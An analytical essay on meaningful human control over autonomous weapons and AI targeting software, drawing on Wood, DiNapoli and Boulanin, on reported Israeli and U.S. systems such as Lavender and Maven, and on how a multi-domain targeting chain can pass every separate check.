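Together, these measures should give users reasonable certainty about what the weapon will do in a particular attack. An active protection system would rely mostly on a narrow target profile and on keeping infantry away from the tank. An armed robot on a busy road would rely much more on its operator, because civilians can't easily be kept off the road.

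Supervision can require a lot of people. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to run a group of robots safely:

$$N_{\text{people}} = N_{\text{vehicles}} + N_{\text{payloads}} + 1$$

Five robots with one gun each would need five people for the robots, five for the guns and one safety officer, or 11 in total. Better software may have reduced that number since, but an army that buys robots because it is short of soldiers will be tempted to use far fewer people.

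The scheme does not establish how much of one measure makes up for the loss of another. If jamming cuts the link to the supervisor, a smaller search area might compensate, but the scheme does not specify how much smaller it should be. A commander who wants to launch can therefore nearly always find some combination of measures that sounds sufficient.

The measures can also fail where people need them most. Boulanin and colleagues accept that the surroundings are hard to control in populated areas. They are also hard to control in orbit, because nobody can close off an orbit and the Outer Space Treaty leaves space open to every state. Oversight of an armed satellite would therefore depend largely on limits built into the weapon, and partly on an operator who is often out of contact.

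### Control exercised beforehand

Wood (2026), a researcher at Hamburg University of Technology, thinks limits set beforehand can be enough even when nobody can intervene after launch. He compares an autonomous weapon to a thermostat, which adjusts the heating by itself but according to the wishes of the person who set it.

His main military example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farms and building sites, or use it at night when farmers are at home. She can also add a camera, require several sensors to agree, or program the weapon never to attack vehicles with certain markings. Some of these choices depend on terrain. On soft ground, a tank may cause so little vibration that requiring a vibration reading would stop the weapon from attacking anything.

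Wood borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the "policy loop", in which people write the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the machine carries them out. He thinks people need to be in the policy loop. The distinction fits a tank's active protection system very well, since the crew makes the important choices before anyone fires a rocket at the tank.

Boulanin and colleagues argue that human involvement at earlier stages cannot replace control measures at the point of use. This is a good objection to relying on an engineer's testing alone, but a weaker one to Wood's position, in which a commander sets limits for a particular attack.

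Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that the battlefield can change after launch, a harder problem that also counted against LOCAAS. The newer version of the Harpy can search for up to nine hours, and in that time the enemy can move a radar next to a school. Wood accepts that longer gaps between launch and impact call for more precautions and that responsible use requires narrow limits. If the limits are narrow enough, the two sides may disagree more about what to call control than about which weapons to allow.

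Wood's definition also makes control easy to achieve. He thinks that a person who fires a gun blindly into the air still has meaningful control over it, even though this is criminally negligent. By that standard, a commander could use a weapon recklessly near a village and still have meaningful control over it. Wood can answer that other rules forbid this, and he does not claim that control alone makes an attack permissible. But then finding that a weapon is under control shows much less about whether an attack is permissible than most people would expect. Wood also assumes that states and armed forces act in good faith. People who write oversight rules can't assume this, because the rules are partly meant for those who act in bad faith.

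### Understanding and shaping outcomes

DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to adopt meaningful human control as its standard for all AI used in targeting. He considers control meaningful if a person can understand and shape the system's outcomes. People can do this as designers and testers, as operators, or as supervisors, and less control in one role requires more in another.

He compares definitions from four organisations. Three of the definitions require the ability to intervene, but he leaves this requirement out because many countries already use defensive weapons that act too fast for it. In his example, the supervisor of a drone swarm may discover a mistake only after some drones have made it, and then correct the rest. He compares her to someone making popcorn, who can't control each kernel but can stop the microwave when the popcorn starts to burn. Her correction can't undo any harm the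 first drones have already caused.

The main advantage of his standard is that it would cover not only weapons but also software used at headquarters to find targets. But he argues that the Pentagon already applies it to autonomous weapons in practice. If so, adopting it would change little about how the Pentagon controls those weapons.

One of DiNapoli's examples reveals a further problem. In it, an autonomous Reaper drone follows enemy fighters through a city, waits until they reach a quieter street, then attacks, killing them and several civilians. The attack may be lawful, but one block later the fighters would have been in a clearing with no civilians. DiNapoli thinks this shows why human control is necessary, since a person might have waited.

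But engineers could have designed and tested that drone thoroughly, which he elsewhere counts as a way of achieving meaningful control. His standard therefore does not guarantee that anyone will be there to think of waiting. To guarantee that, it would have to require a person at the moment of attack, at least when there is time and civilians are nearby. Engineers could also program the drone to wait when waiting has no disadvantage, but someone would have to think of that in advance.

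None of the four approaches sets the level of control by domain. They differ on how much a person must do and when, but they base those requirements on the target, the surroundings, the weapon's predictability and the consequences of a mistake.

### When satellites, software and weapons form one chain

Another weakness of domain rules is that one attack can pass through several domains. A satellite photographs a building, software on the ground labels it a headquarters, and an aircraft bombs it.

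In 2020 the U.S. Army tested most of such a chain in an exercise called Project Convergence. DiNapoli describes how a ground station called TITAN combined data from various sources. A program called Prometheus used the data to recognise threats and produce coordinates, and another called FIRESTORM matched each target with a weapon. Michael Meier, a senior Army lawyer, pointed out that none of the three is a weapon system, so the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not govern them.

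Maven is the best-known American system of this type. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. It grew into the Maven Smart System, which combines data from satellites, aircraft and other sensors to help staff find targets. In February 2024 an official at U.S. Central Command told Bloomberg News that Maven had helped to find targets for air strikes in the Middle East, and that people checked the AI's work at each step, which would put a human in the loop. Her account does not establish how much those people could check independently.

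When AI generates targets quickly, human review can become the bottleneck. Israel's Gospel system, for example, recommends targets to analysts. According to press reports that DiNapoli collects, the Israeli military used to run out of good targets during a war, but AI helped it produce new ones faster than it could attack them. Analysts in that position have to review more targets or spend less time on each.

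Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham that Lavender, another Israeli system, had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Abraham published their accounts in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. The officers also said the army knew that about 10 percent of the identifications were wrong.

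The Israeli military disputed this account. It said it did not use AI to identify terrorists, described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

If the officers' figures were right and applied to the whole list, they would imply

$$37{,}000 \times 10\% = 3{,}700 \text{ people wrongly marked} \qquad \frac{37{,}000 \times 20\ \text{s}}{3{,}600\ \text{s/h}} \approx 206 \text{ hours of review}$$

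One officer could finish that review in about five working weeks, which shows how little human attention a formal approval may involve. The army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list.

Wood thinks software like this can weaken human judgement more than an autonomous weapon does, even if a person makes every decision to strike. Someone who launches the anti-tank weapon in his example has to think about the mission in advance, while an analyst who sees the machine's answer first may adopt it. The effect depends on design and training, and an analyst with time and separate evidence may decide better with the software than without it. But Wood's argument is a good reason to doubt that a person in a targeting office always has more control than a person who sets limits on a weapon.

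Neither the children's deaths in the 2026 strike on a school in Minab nor the Pentagon's decision to investigate establishes that AI chose the school. Showing that AI did so would require evidence that software proposed or mislabeled the building and that the people who approved the strike relied on that output. An analyst using an old map could make the same mistake without AI. Maven's use in other strikes doesn't settle whether AI chose the school, and neither does the Pentagon's general assurance that its AI does not select targets autonomously.

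### How a chain can pass every check

Suppose armed forces set a separate rule for each domain. Satellites may collect images without approval, because taking a picture harms nobody. On the ground, an officer must approve every target that software proposes. In the air, a pilot must confirm that the target is on the approved list before releasing a weapon.

A satellite photographs a walled compound. Software matches it to a military site in an old database and adds it to the target list, but the army left years ago and the compound is now a school. An officer sees the label and a recent image of the roof, and approves the target. The pilot confirms that the coordinates match the list, and attacks. Everyone has followed the rule for their own domain without asking what the building is used for now.

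Testing each part separately can miss the problem too. Suppose that an attack is sound only if the location, the label, the database entry and the choice of weapon are all right. If each is right 95 percent of the time and the errors are independent, the whole chain is right only

$$0.95^4 \approx 81\%$$

of the time. Each part could pass a test that demanded 95 percent, while nearly one attack in five contained an error.

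Adding reviewers may not help much if they all rely on the same label. If three people each catch half of the wrong targets and check independently, one wrong target in eight gets through. If all three rely on the same label, they may all miss the same targets, and up to half could get through.

Accountability becomes harder as well. DiNapoli imagines a drone that is sent to kill a man in a blue hat but kills a civilian instead. If the commander's description fitted several men, the commander is mainly responsible. If the drone mistook yellow for blue, its designers and testers may be. If it could never tell those colours apart and nobody had told the commander, the people who trained its operators may be. Investigators need records from the whole chain to tell these cases apart, and if three services each keep their own, they may not have recorded what the others assumed.

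Armed forces could deal with much of this by making one person responsible for examining the whole decision before any attack that can be delayed. That person would need to know how old each piece of evidence is, which reports come from the same source, and what nobody has checked. They would also need the authority to stop the attack, whichever service owns the satellite or the aircraft.

Commanders should test the whole targeting chain too, for example by putting a known school on the target list in an exercise and seeing whether anyone removes it. Missile-defence crews have no time for a full review during an attack, so they would need to run similar tests beforehand, using a friendly aircraft instead of a school.
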